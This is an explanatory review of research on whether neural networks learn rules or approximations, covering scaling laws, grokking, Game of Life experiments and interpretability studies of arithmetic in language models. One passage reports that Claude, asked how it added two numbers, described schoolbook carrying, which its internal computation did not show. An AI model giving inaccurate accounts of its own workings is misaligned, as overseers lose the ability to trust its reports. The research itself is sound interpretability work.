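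Two units had captured the parabola's symmetry but not its formula. With the parameters Liu and Tegmark published for one such network, the output is 3.99 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, but about 44 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Finding the symmetry inside this network could therefore mislead someone into thinking it had learned the rule, which it doesn't follow outside the training range.

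Mirror-image units also appeared in a network of 10,000 units. Liu and Tegmark propose that a wide network contains many small solutions of this kind and averages them. Averaging n independent measurements cuts their squared error to 1/n of its original value, which would explain the exponent of 1. In support of this, a network of 20 units did about as well as their formula predicts for two averaged networks of 10. However, a network of two units did far better than two averaged single units. According to a note on the paper, the theory is "questionable" but the experimental results stand. If averaging is the cause, the extra parameters added more copies of the same approximate solution rather than finer pieces or new skills.

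Liu and Tegmark extend the idea to language models. If a model's width grows as the cube root of its parameter count, averaging gives an exponent of 1/3. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 measured 0.34. Liu and Tegmark say the match may be a coincidence, and they are right to be cautious, because 12 dimensions or skill frequencies of k^(−1.34) would match just as well. The 0.34 is also far from OpenAI's 0.076, partly because the Chinchilla formula lets the loss level off at a floor set by the unpredictable part of text, while the OpenAI formula lets it fall towards zero. Matching one exponent is weak evidence when the exponent depends so much on how researchers fit the curve.

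### Scaling the data as well

The quantization model also predicts how loss falls with more data, which makes it easier to test. It assumes that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill, so the number of skills it can learn from D training examples is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). The exponent for data is then α/(1+α), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. Sharma and Kaplan noted in 2020 that measured exponents for data were nearly always slightly larger than those for parameters, which counts against the model. The Chinchilla figures fit the model better. Given an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, it predicts 0.25 for data, and the measured value was 0.28.

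Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested how parameters and data interact by training models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens of text, repeated over multiple passes. Extra text helped the larger models more. The Chinchilla formula predicts equal gains for small and large models, because it has separate terms for parameters and data. A formula derived from the quantization model allows for the difference, and halved the typical error, from 0.027 to 0.013, with one fewer adjustable number. The best fit, with an error of 0.008, came from a variant with an extra number for how sharply the limit shifts from model size to data. This is only mild support for discrete skills, because any theory in which the scarcer resource limits the gains from the other would predict a similar interaction, and the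 extra number in the best-fitting formula doesn't come from the theory of skills.

In these tests, researchers still fit the exponents to training runs. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as the number of preceding tokens, n, increases, which the paper describes as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, described as n^(−β).

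A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about P^(−1/2), and a model cannot learn from links weaker than the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the furthest distance at which earlier text is useful:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

More data lengthens this horizon, and the uncertainty that remains at the horizon sets the loss:

loss above the floor ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured γ = 0.325. If β were 1, a value chosen here only for illustration, 100 times as much data would make the horizon 10 times as long and roughly halve the loss above the floor.

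The prediction closely matched the training curves of two kinds of transformer, on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, with no adjustable parameters. It isn't wholly independent of training, because there are far too many possible contexts to count directly, so γ had to be estimated from the losses of trained models. But different transformer designs gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text.

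The theory doesn't involve discrete skills, so its success is no evidence for them. Its success does count against the crudest kind of local fitting. The theory works only if a model quickly learns to use nearly everything within its horizon, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and methods that count short word sequences to fail at this. The number of possible contexts grows so rapidly with their length that a method treating each one as a separate point cannot learn fast enough. Deep transformers evidently can, at least on these two collections, so they must be using something that many contexts share. The theory leaves open whether that is a rule or a set of reusable shortcuts.

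### Why larger models keep rare skills

Larger models also seem to learn things that smaller ones never do, however long they train. In the quantization model, this is because small networks lack the capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small networks instead keep forgetting what they learn. They first trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some common and some rare. Every network could have learned the rare tasks if trained on those alone. But in a narrow network, updates for the common tasks overwrote what it had just learned about a rare task before the next example of that task arrived. A wide network soon mastered the common tasks, so their updates became weak and what it learned about the rare task could accumulate.

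They confirmed the role of forgetting by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplying all the missed examples at once. The total number of examples stayed the same, but longer gaps hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. In one task, 100 arbitrary tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned to order unseen pairs correctly. Models that succeeded represented the order along a single direction in an early layer, which the researchers found by its causal effect on the answers. In a second task, a form of addition, only larger models given frequent examples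 showed grokking, a late jump from memorised answers to correct answers on unseen cases.

The models' updates were also consistent with the forgetting explanation. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often changed the same units as updates from the comparison task, while in a model with a billion parameters the two sets of updates hardly overlapped.

These results favour the explanation based on discrete skills over the one based on ever finer local fits, because the models learned tasks roughly in order of frequency, as Michaud and colleagues assume. They also show larger models finding the structure behind tasks that smaller models fail at, which is a problem for the case against scale. An ordering of the tokens gives the answer for every pair, including new pairs that a table of memorised pairs would lack. The test was still fairly easy, because the model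 had already seen both tokens of each new pair in other pairs.

Developers can help a model learn and retain a rare skill by training it on more examples of that skill or by making the model larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples may be cheaper. Developers do this when they put more mathematics into the training text, which can make a model much better at proofs without making it larger.

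Learning a rarely needed skill would barely change the average loss. If a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it cuts the loss on that token from 5 bits to zero, the average loss falls by 0.000005 bits. A model could therefore go from guessing at long additions to applying the exact rule without a visible change in its loss curve.

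## Modular addition and the Game of Life

Nobody knows the full rule behind ordinary text, so researchers cannot check whether a language model has found it. They can check with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by a fixed rule, because the rules are known. Elton expected networks to find such rules only rarely, partly because of an experiment with the Game of Life.

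### Why Elton expected exact rules to be rare

In *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, Elton argued that a network learns an exact rule only if its architecture can implement the rule and training happens to find it. He thought training would usually miss the rule that generated the data because many other functions fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. He had trained decision trees that were equally accurate on test data but worked very differently inside.

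Commenters replied that training doesn't choose among these functions at random. Developers usually add regularisation, which favours simpler functions. One common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. Another commenter noted that infinitely many functions fit the training data and fail on everything else, yet trained networks reliably do well on test data. Something in the training procedure must therefore favour simpler functions, though nobody yet knows exactly what.

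Elton had written that deep learning has no good way to favour simpler models, apart from using fewer parameters. He conceded that this was "horribly sloppy", but still thought the Rashomon effect mattered, because networks that start from different random values often reach similar accuracy with different internal workings. The point about test data seems to rule out the idea that training picks just any function that fits the training data, but it doesn't show that the simple function a network finds is the true rule.

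### Grokking

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so on a clock 10 + 3 = 1. This is addition modulo 12, and a table of 144 sums covers every case. With a larger modulus, researchers can train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) did this with small transformers of about 400,000 parameters and several operations, mostly modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Similarity is a poor guide here, as it was for Gray's rows of cells. Changing one number in an addition, such as 20 + 31 to 20 + 32, always changes the answer, so the training examples most like a missing one all give the wrong sum, except for the same pair in reverse order.

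The main example in Power and colleagues' paper was division modulo 97, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b modulo 97. A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of it right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

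The delay depends on how much of the table is used for training. With plenty of examples, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. In one task with scarce data, removing another 1% of the examples lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method, which supports the commenters, but it wasn't essential, since the million-step run used none. A short formula evidently doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Even with 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised the examples and never generalised in the time allowed.

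Later experiments found grokking in more settings. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated the delay on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other methods that use no neural network. They suggest that it can happen wherever complexity and error guide the search for a solution. These results only partly answer Elton, because a network that improves late on photographs hasn't necessarily found an exact rule for them, and researchers have to look inside it to see what it has learned.

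### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did so for a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), it added nearly all the remaining pairs correctly.

The network adds numbers roughly the way hours add on a clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum, 390 degrees, is one full turn plus 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around several circles at once. On circle k, each number is k/113 of a full turn past the previous one, an angle of w = 2πk/113. The calculation then has three steps.

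1. The network looks up a and b in a learned table, which gives the cosine and sine of the angles wa and wb.
2. It adds the angles by multiplying these values, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right sum.

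A single circle would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the right one. On circle 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, and a full turn is 113. The network separates such answers by adding the scores from five circles (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is too high by 8 scores about 1.4.

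Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network, and the results are very direct evidence that it learned a rule. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, and removing all five reduced performance to chance. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the other components had only been adding noise. Replacing 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines left the accuracy unchanged.

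The same tools showed when the network learned the rule. For the first 1,400 epochs, it memorised its training examples without using the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, removing those frequencies made its answers on the training examples progressively worse, so the network was already switching to the angle method. Its test score hardly changed because the memorised answers still interfered. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the test score rose sharply.

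The angle method needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay favours it once it works. These networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. This is the mechanism the commenters described to Elton, at least in a one-layer network trained on one task. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, proposes using high learning rates and strong regularisation to trigger grokking in models with trillions of parameters.

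### The clock and the pizza

Not every network adds this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. The one described above, called the Clock, relies on multiplication, which attention can perform. When the attention weights were fixed so that attention could no longer multiply, the network still placed its numbers on circles, but it averaged the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles.

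On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6 (8 + 10 is 18, which is 6 after a full turn), and both midpoints are on the line from 3 through the centre to 9. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. Finding the nearest line takes absolute values instead of multiplication. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), so ReLU units can carry out an addition rule even though they could not continue the parabola.

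The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

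This is an example of the Rashomon effect. Small changes to the network's design produced different algorithms from the same data, and some networks used more complicated arrangements than the Clock or the Pizza. But the Clock and the Pizza both fill in the missing sums without a stored table. Elton was right that networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, and they can all still use a rule.

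The two algorithms may not be very different. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the various circuits. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks also settle on a few frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such frequencies emerge in a two-layer network without attention through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the outcome depends on lucky random starting values. These papers disagree about how many algorithms there are, but they agree that the networks have learned the circular structure.

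However, the rule covers only the numbers in the table. The network looks up each number's place on the circles, which it learned from examples. It has no entry for 500, and if a programmer added one, its initial place would be random. A person who understands clock arithmetic would subtract 113 four times and use 48 instead. These experiments therefore show a network applying a rule to new pairs of familiar numbers, but cannot show whether it would extrapolate to new numbers.

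### The Game of Life in 25 parameters

In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970, every cell of a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, first worked out by hand how a tiny ReLU network could follow this rule exactly. If n is the number of live neighbours and s is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, the network computes

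next state = max(0, max(0, n + s − 2) − 10·max(0, n + s/10 − 3))

A dead cell with three live neighbours gets 1 − 0 = 1. With four, it gets 2 − 10 = −8, which the outer ReLU turns into 0. A final layer sharpens the result. The whole network has 25 parameters. ReLU units can compute this rule exactly because a cell can be in only 18 situations (two states and nine possible counts). The network is convolutional, so it applies the same calculation at every cell and works on a board of any size.

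Springer and Kenyon then trained networks of this design from random starting values, each on a million random boards of 32 by 32 cells. They counted a network as successful only if it made no errors. Of 64 networks built to predict one step, 3 succeeded, and of 64 built to predict two steps, none did. For more than half to succeed, networks needed three times the minimum number of units for one step and four times for two. For three, four or five steps, fewer than half succeeded even with 24 times the minimum. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) tried better-chosen training boards, but never got a minimal network to learn three or more steps.

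Elton cited this as a case in which a network could represent the rule but training didn't find it. That fairly describes the minimal networks, whose success depended heavily on luck. Flipping the sign of one starting value in a network that had succeeded made it fail about 20% of the time. But the larger networks that succeeded had learned the exact rule, since only the exact rule would have met the standard. The spare units helped by giving training more chances to find the rule, rather than by allowing finer approximations, as critics of scale would expect.

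The choice of unit also matters a great deal. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, repeated the one-step experiment with ten kinds of unit. Minimal ReLU networks failed in all 16 runs, while SiLU networks with the same 25 parameters succeeded in 15. A network whose units fit their own quadratic curves succeeded in all 128 runs, with 34 parameters. Ahmed and Davis attribute the ReLU failures to a mismatch with the game's rule, since a cell can live with two or three live neighbours but dies with more, while a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises. SiLU is a general-purpose unit that wasn't designed for the Game of Life, so its success makes the failure Elton cited weak evidence about neural networks in general.

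### Transformers on the same game

The design of a convolutional network already assumes that only neighbouring cells matter, whereas a transformer receives the board as one long row of symbols and has to learn which ones are neighbours.

Berkovich and Buehler (2024), in *LifeGPT*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 10,000 random Game of Life boards of 32 by 32 cells, each paired with its next state. According to *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), the model predicted the next state perfectly for 109 of 110 new boards. There are 2^1024 possible boards, so it cannot have done this by memorising them. But it hadn't learned the rule exactly. When Berkovich and Buehler fed its predictions back in, starting from a pattern called the r-pentomino, it got one cell wrong early on and the later boards came out wrong too.

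They also trained a version only on boards with about half the cells alive. It got more than 99.5% of cells right on boards that were at least 40% full, but fewer than 80% on some boards that were 10 to 30% full. On a random half-full board, about 11% of cells are dead with exactly three live neighbours and so come alive, which makes it seem unlikely that births were too rare in training for the model to learn, as they suggest. All 512 possible patterns of a cell and its neighbours are equally common on such boards, and 10,000 boards contain each pattern about 20,000 times. The emptier boards therefore contained no local pattern that was new to the model. Its answers must have depended on something besides a cell's neighbourhood, and it failed on some boards outside the training range, as the case against scale predicts. Training on boards of every density nearly eliminated the problem.

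In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) set a stricter test on a smaller board, 8 by 8 with edges that wrap around. A model saw eight successive boards and had to predict all 512 cells of the next eight without error. Standard transformers of four sizes, from 166,000 to 6.6 million parameters, scored 100% on the Game of Life. So transformers can learn the game exactly, but a small design change can prevent this. When Guo and Liu replaced the learned table of positions with the encoding most language models use, which treats the board as a single line, a small transformer scored 39.1%. Nearly all the errors were at the edges, where the board wraps around. Encoding rows and columns separately raised the score to 100% with no extra parameters.

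A transformer with a learned table of positions has the same limit as the addition networks, because the table has no entry for a cell beyond the 8 by 8 board. The network in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) learned a circuit of logic gates for a single cell and its neighbours, and it could run the Game of Life on a larger grid than it had trained on.

Guo and Liu also tested whether transformers could infer a rule that was not in their training data. The Game of Life is one of 262,144 rules that depend only on a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. Guo and Liu trained transformers on half of these rules and tested them on the other half, so the models had to infer each new rule from the eight boards they were given. The transformers did nearly as well on the new rules as on the ones they had trained on, so they were not recalling memorised rules.

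*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) examined how transformers do this on a similar task. It hypothesised that the first layer gathers each cell's neighbourhood, and the second finds earlier cells with the same neighbourhood and copies what happened to them. Blocking attention to the cells relevant under this hypothesis reduced accuracy, while blocking attention to the same number of random cells had little effect. This lookup is a nearest-neighbour method of the kind Elton described. It gives exact answers here because the transformer has learned which cases count as the same.

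But the standard transformers in Guo and Liu's test did this unreliably, and larger ones were not consistently better. From smallest to largest, they completed 26%, 86%, 37% and 53% of the unseen rules without error. Giving the smallest one direct access to each cell's previous neighbourhood raised its score to 99.9%. A model with only 2,600 parameters, which stored every situation with its outcome, completed all the unseen rules without error.

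## Addition and multiplication in large language models

The networks that grokked modular addition were trained only on that task. A language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums occur in its training text, while also learning from the rest of that text. Researchers have traced how several models add small numbers, and much of what they found looks like a set of local fits, although some parts are exact.

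### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because a single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, they trained a substitute for part of the model. It was built from 30 million "features", each of which often responds to one recognisable thing. They then mapped which features influenced which. The substitute is only approximate, so they tested the maps by changing values inside Claude itself.

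For "36+59=", the map shows two parallel calculations. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other calculation finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

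Described this way, the method needs no carrying, and the estimate can be off by almost 5 without affecting the answer. A larger error would give 85 or 105, each off by exactly ten. The method also needs far less memory than a full table, because there are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 but only 100 pairs of last digits.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The map for that conversation showed the same features as before and no sign of the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to add through one process and learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of whether it follows a rule.

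The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active for a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and so would end at minute 45. It was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A method that compared whole passages would be unlikely to treat a citation as similar to a sum, so Claude must have learned something more general than a list of sums.

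The map covers one model and a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successful cases.

### Neurons that respond to patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The test problems, such as 226 − 68, were short, covered all four basic operations, and used numbers that each model reads as single symbols. To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced one component's values with its values from a different problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) copied the numbers and the operator to the final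 position, where the later layers worked out the answer. When the researchers held every other component at its average value, the model kept 96% of its score for the correct answer.

The model needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers. Plotting their activity for every pair of numbers showed recognisable patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of those results. Others responded when the first number was even, when the result had certain digits, or when the two numbers were the same. Together, such neurons can pick out an answer that none of them could work out alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those from 155 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag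 of heuristics".

They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern, though a neuron had to match only 60% of the problems that fitted the pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because other neurons still raised the right answer's score. Problems the model got wrong usually had plenty of relevant neurons too, but together those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score than on problems it got right.

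Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check when the heuristics arose. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already depended on them. The final set of heuristics then formed gradually. In the earlier copies, neurons that kept their role until the end of training provided on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The researchers found no sudden switch to a new method like the one in the networks that grokked modular addition.

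### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. Nine quantities were enough to describe most of what the models used to represent a number a:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places numbers along a line, and each value of T places them around a circle. A line combined with a circle gives a helix, and here four circles share one line. All numbers with the same last digit are at the same point on the circle with T = 10. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, while the line and the circle with T = 100 show roughly how large a number is.

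Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, like the Clock networks in the previous section. On the 10-circle each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the 100-circle each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The smaller circles again help separate close answers, since 94 and 95 are ten times as far apart on the 10-circle as on the 100-circle.

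To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced its internal values for the first number with values calculated from the nine quantities. At the best layer, the calculated values were 86% as effective as the real ones at restoring the correct answer. Values from a polynomial with the same number of terms were 37% as effective. Layers 14 to 18 combined the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum, and later layers used that helix to produce the answer. The researchers couldn't determine how the helices were combined, but they suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles.

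### Whether the two findings conflict

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and the helix paper studied two of the same models, and their findings mostly describe different levels of the same calculation, though later papers often present them as rivals. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), for example, classifies the first as "heuristic" evidence and the second as "algorithmic". The helix describes how a model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe when individual neurons become active. A neuron that responds to one point on the 10-circle of the sum looks like a heuristic for results with a certain last digit, and one that responds to part of the 100-circle looks like a heuristic for a range. In GPT-J, the inputs to the most important neurons rose and fell mainly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Calculating those inputs from a formula based on the helix preserved about 75% of the neurons'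 performance. Claude's separate calculations of size and last digit also fit this description.

The two teams disagree about whether the result is an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that language models "naturally learn to implement complex mathematical algorithms", while Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic features only part of a larger collection of heuristics. The answer depends on what layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J compute, which nobody has explained. If they multiply sines and cosines, GPT-J has a formula that works for every pair of numbers on the helix. If each neuron covers a patch of number pairs and the neurons' outputs add up to roughly the right position, GPT-J is approximating the rotation piece by piece. It is imprecise either way, since it gets nearly a fifth of the sums wrong. Llama 3.1 is much more accurate, but the helix explains less of its behaviour. The fit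 also covers only numbers below 100, and GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

### Carrying in longer sums

Longer numbers take up several symbols, so a model has to line up their digits and carry between columns. Because it writes the answer from left to right, it must also compute the carry into each column before it writes any of the digits to the right, whereas children learn at school to work from right to left.

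*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most errors came from shifting one number a few places relative to the other, or from getting a borderline carry wrong, either by carrying from a column that added up to 9 or by failing to carry from one that added up to 10. Together, these mistakes accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three.

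*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers an explanation for the borderline errors. It proposes that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the columns to the right, starting with the nearest, that quantity is

r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

In 36 + 59, the ones digits add up to 15, and dividing by 10 gives 1.5, which safely rounds down to a carry of 1. In 34 + 25, the same calculation gives 0.9, so a small error can push it up to 1 and turn the answer from 59 into 69. Errors cluster where this quantity is close to a whole number. A person who knew the rule but sometimes forgot to carry would have no reason to forget mainly when a column added up to exactly 10. This pattern is strong evidence that these models approximate a rule with a sharp threshold.

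The fall in accuracy with length is weaker evidence, because a model that applied the same procedure to every column, with occasional errors, would also get worse as numbers got longer. Bie and colleagues found that errors on borderline carries were largely independent of each other, so a model that gets each one wrong with probability p gets all n right with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of columns are borderline when the digits are random, so a model that gets 5% of them wrong would add only about 38% of 100-digit pairs correctly, even with no other mistakes.

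### A small network that learned to multiply

Multiplication involves more steps than addition. *Faith and Fate* (2023) reported that transformers struggled with it when given examples in the prompt, when trained further on questions and answers, and even when trained to write out the steps. It argued that small errors accumulate. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products. If each product is right 99% of the time, all 16 are right only about 85% of the time, not counting errors in adding them up.

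Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied what goes wrong during training. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. Each digit of the product then comes from a running total:

total(k) = the sum of all products aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from total(k − 1)

The last digit of each total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next total. For 12 × 34, the first total is 2·4 = 8. The second is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The third is 1·3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten products of digits.

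Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems with answers but no intermediate steps, written from the last digit to the first. The model got about 81% of digits right but fewer than 1% of whole products. It soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest, and later the third lowest, but never the four in between. A 12-layer network failed in the same way.

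The same small network reached 100% accuracy when its training examples at first included written steps. On each pass through the data, the researchers deleted a few more symbols of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained and the network had to do the steps internally. Its first layer gathered pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the text. Its second layer then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. A probe could read the running totals from this network much more accurately than from the one that failed. The successful network also arranged the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, which corresponds to the helix's circles for T = 2 and T = 5.

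In a third version, the network trained without written steps but was also penalised for errors in the running totals, and it reached 99%. Two layers are therefore enough to carry out the procedure, but ordinary training didn't find it, as Elton would have expected. Both remedies worked by giving the network information about the intermediate steps.

The format of the problem also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the problem as a single line of symbols. It instead arranges the digit products in a grid, where each step needs only nearby entries, and reports that 321 parameters are then enough.

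Bai and colleagues say that scaling doesn't help, but their own comparison stops at 12 layers. They also mention an earlier 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy, which they count as a failure although it is far better than 1%.

### What models can multiply in 2026

Much larger models can now multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models ten solved examples and then had them answer 1,000 new problems immediately. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. Others did much worse, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.7% and GPT-5.2 at 33.2%, though differences in how companies run their models make the ranking unreliable. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the best models can hardly have memorised the answers. But their training may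 well have included worked multiplications, so these scores don't show that models can learn to multiply from questions and answers alone.

For longer numbers the best evidence is informal. *LLM Mental Math*, a public test of seven multiplication problems, ranges from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. In an earlier run, average accuracy was 96% on the easiest problem, 66% with four digits, 24% with six and 10% with seven. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered every problem correctly. The earlier run marked every model wrong on the nine-digit problem, but it compared their answers with a rounded value, so the improvement on that problem may be smaller than it looks. The test also includes reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, so it provides little evidence of what a model can do in one step.

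Written steps also help with unfamiliar notation, but not reliably. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested open reasoning models in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. On six-digit multiplications, R1-14B was right on 14% of first attempts but solved 84% of the problems within 32 attempts. Guessing would almost never produce a correct answer this long, so the model evidently had a workable method but often made mistakes carrying it out.

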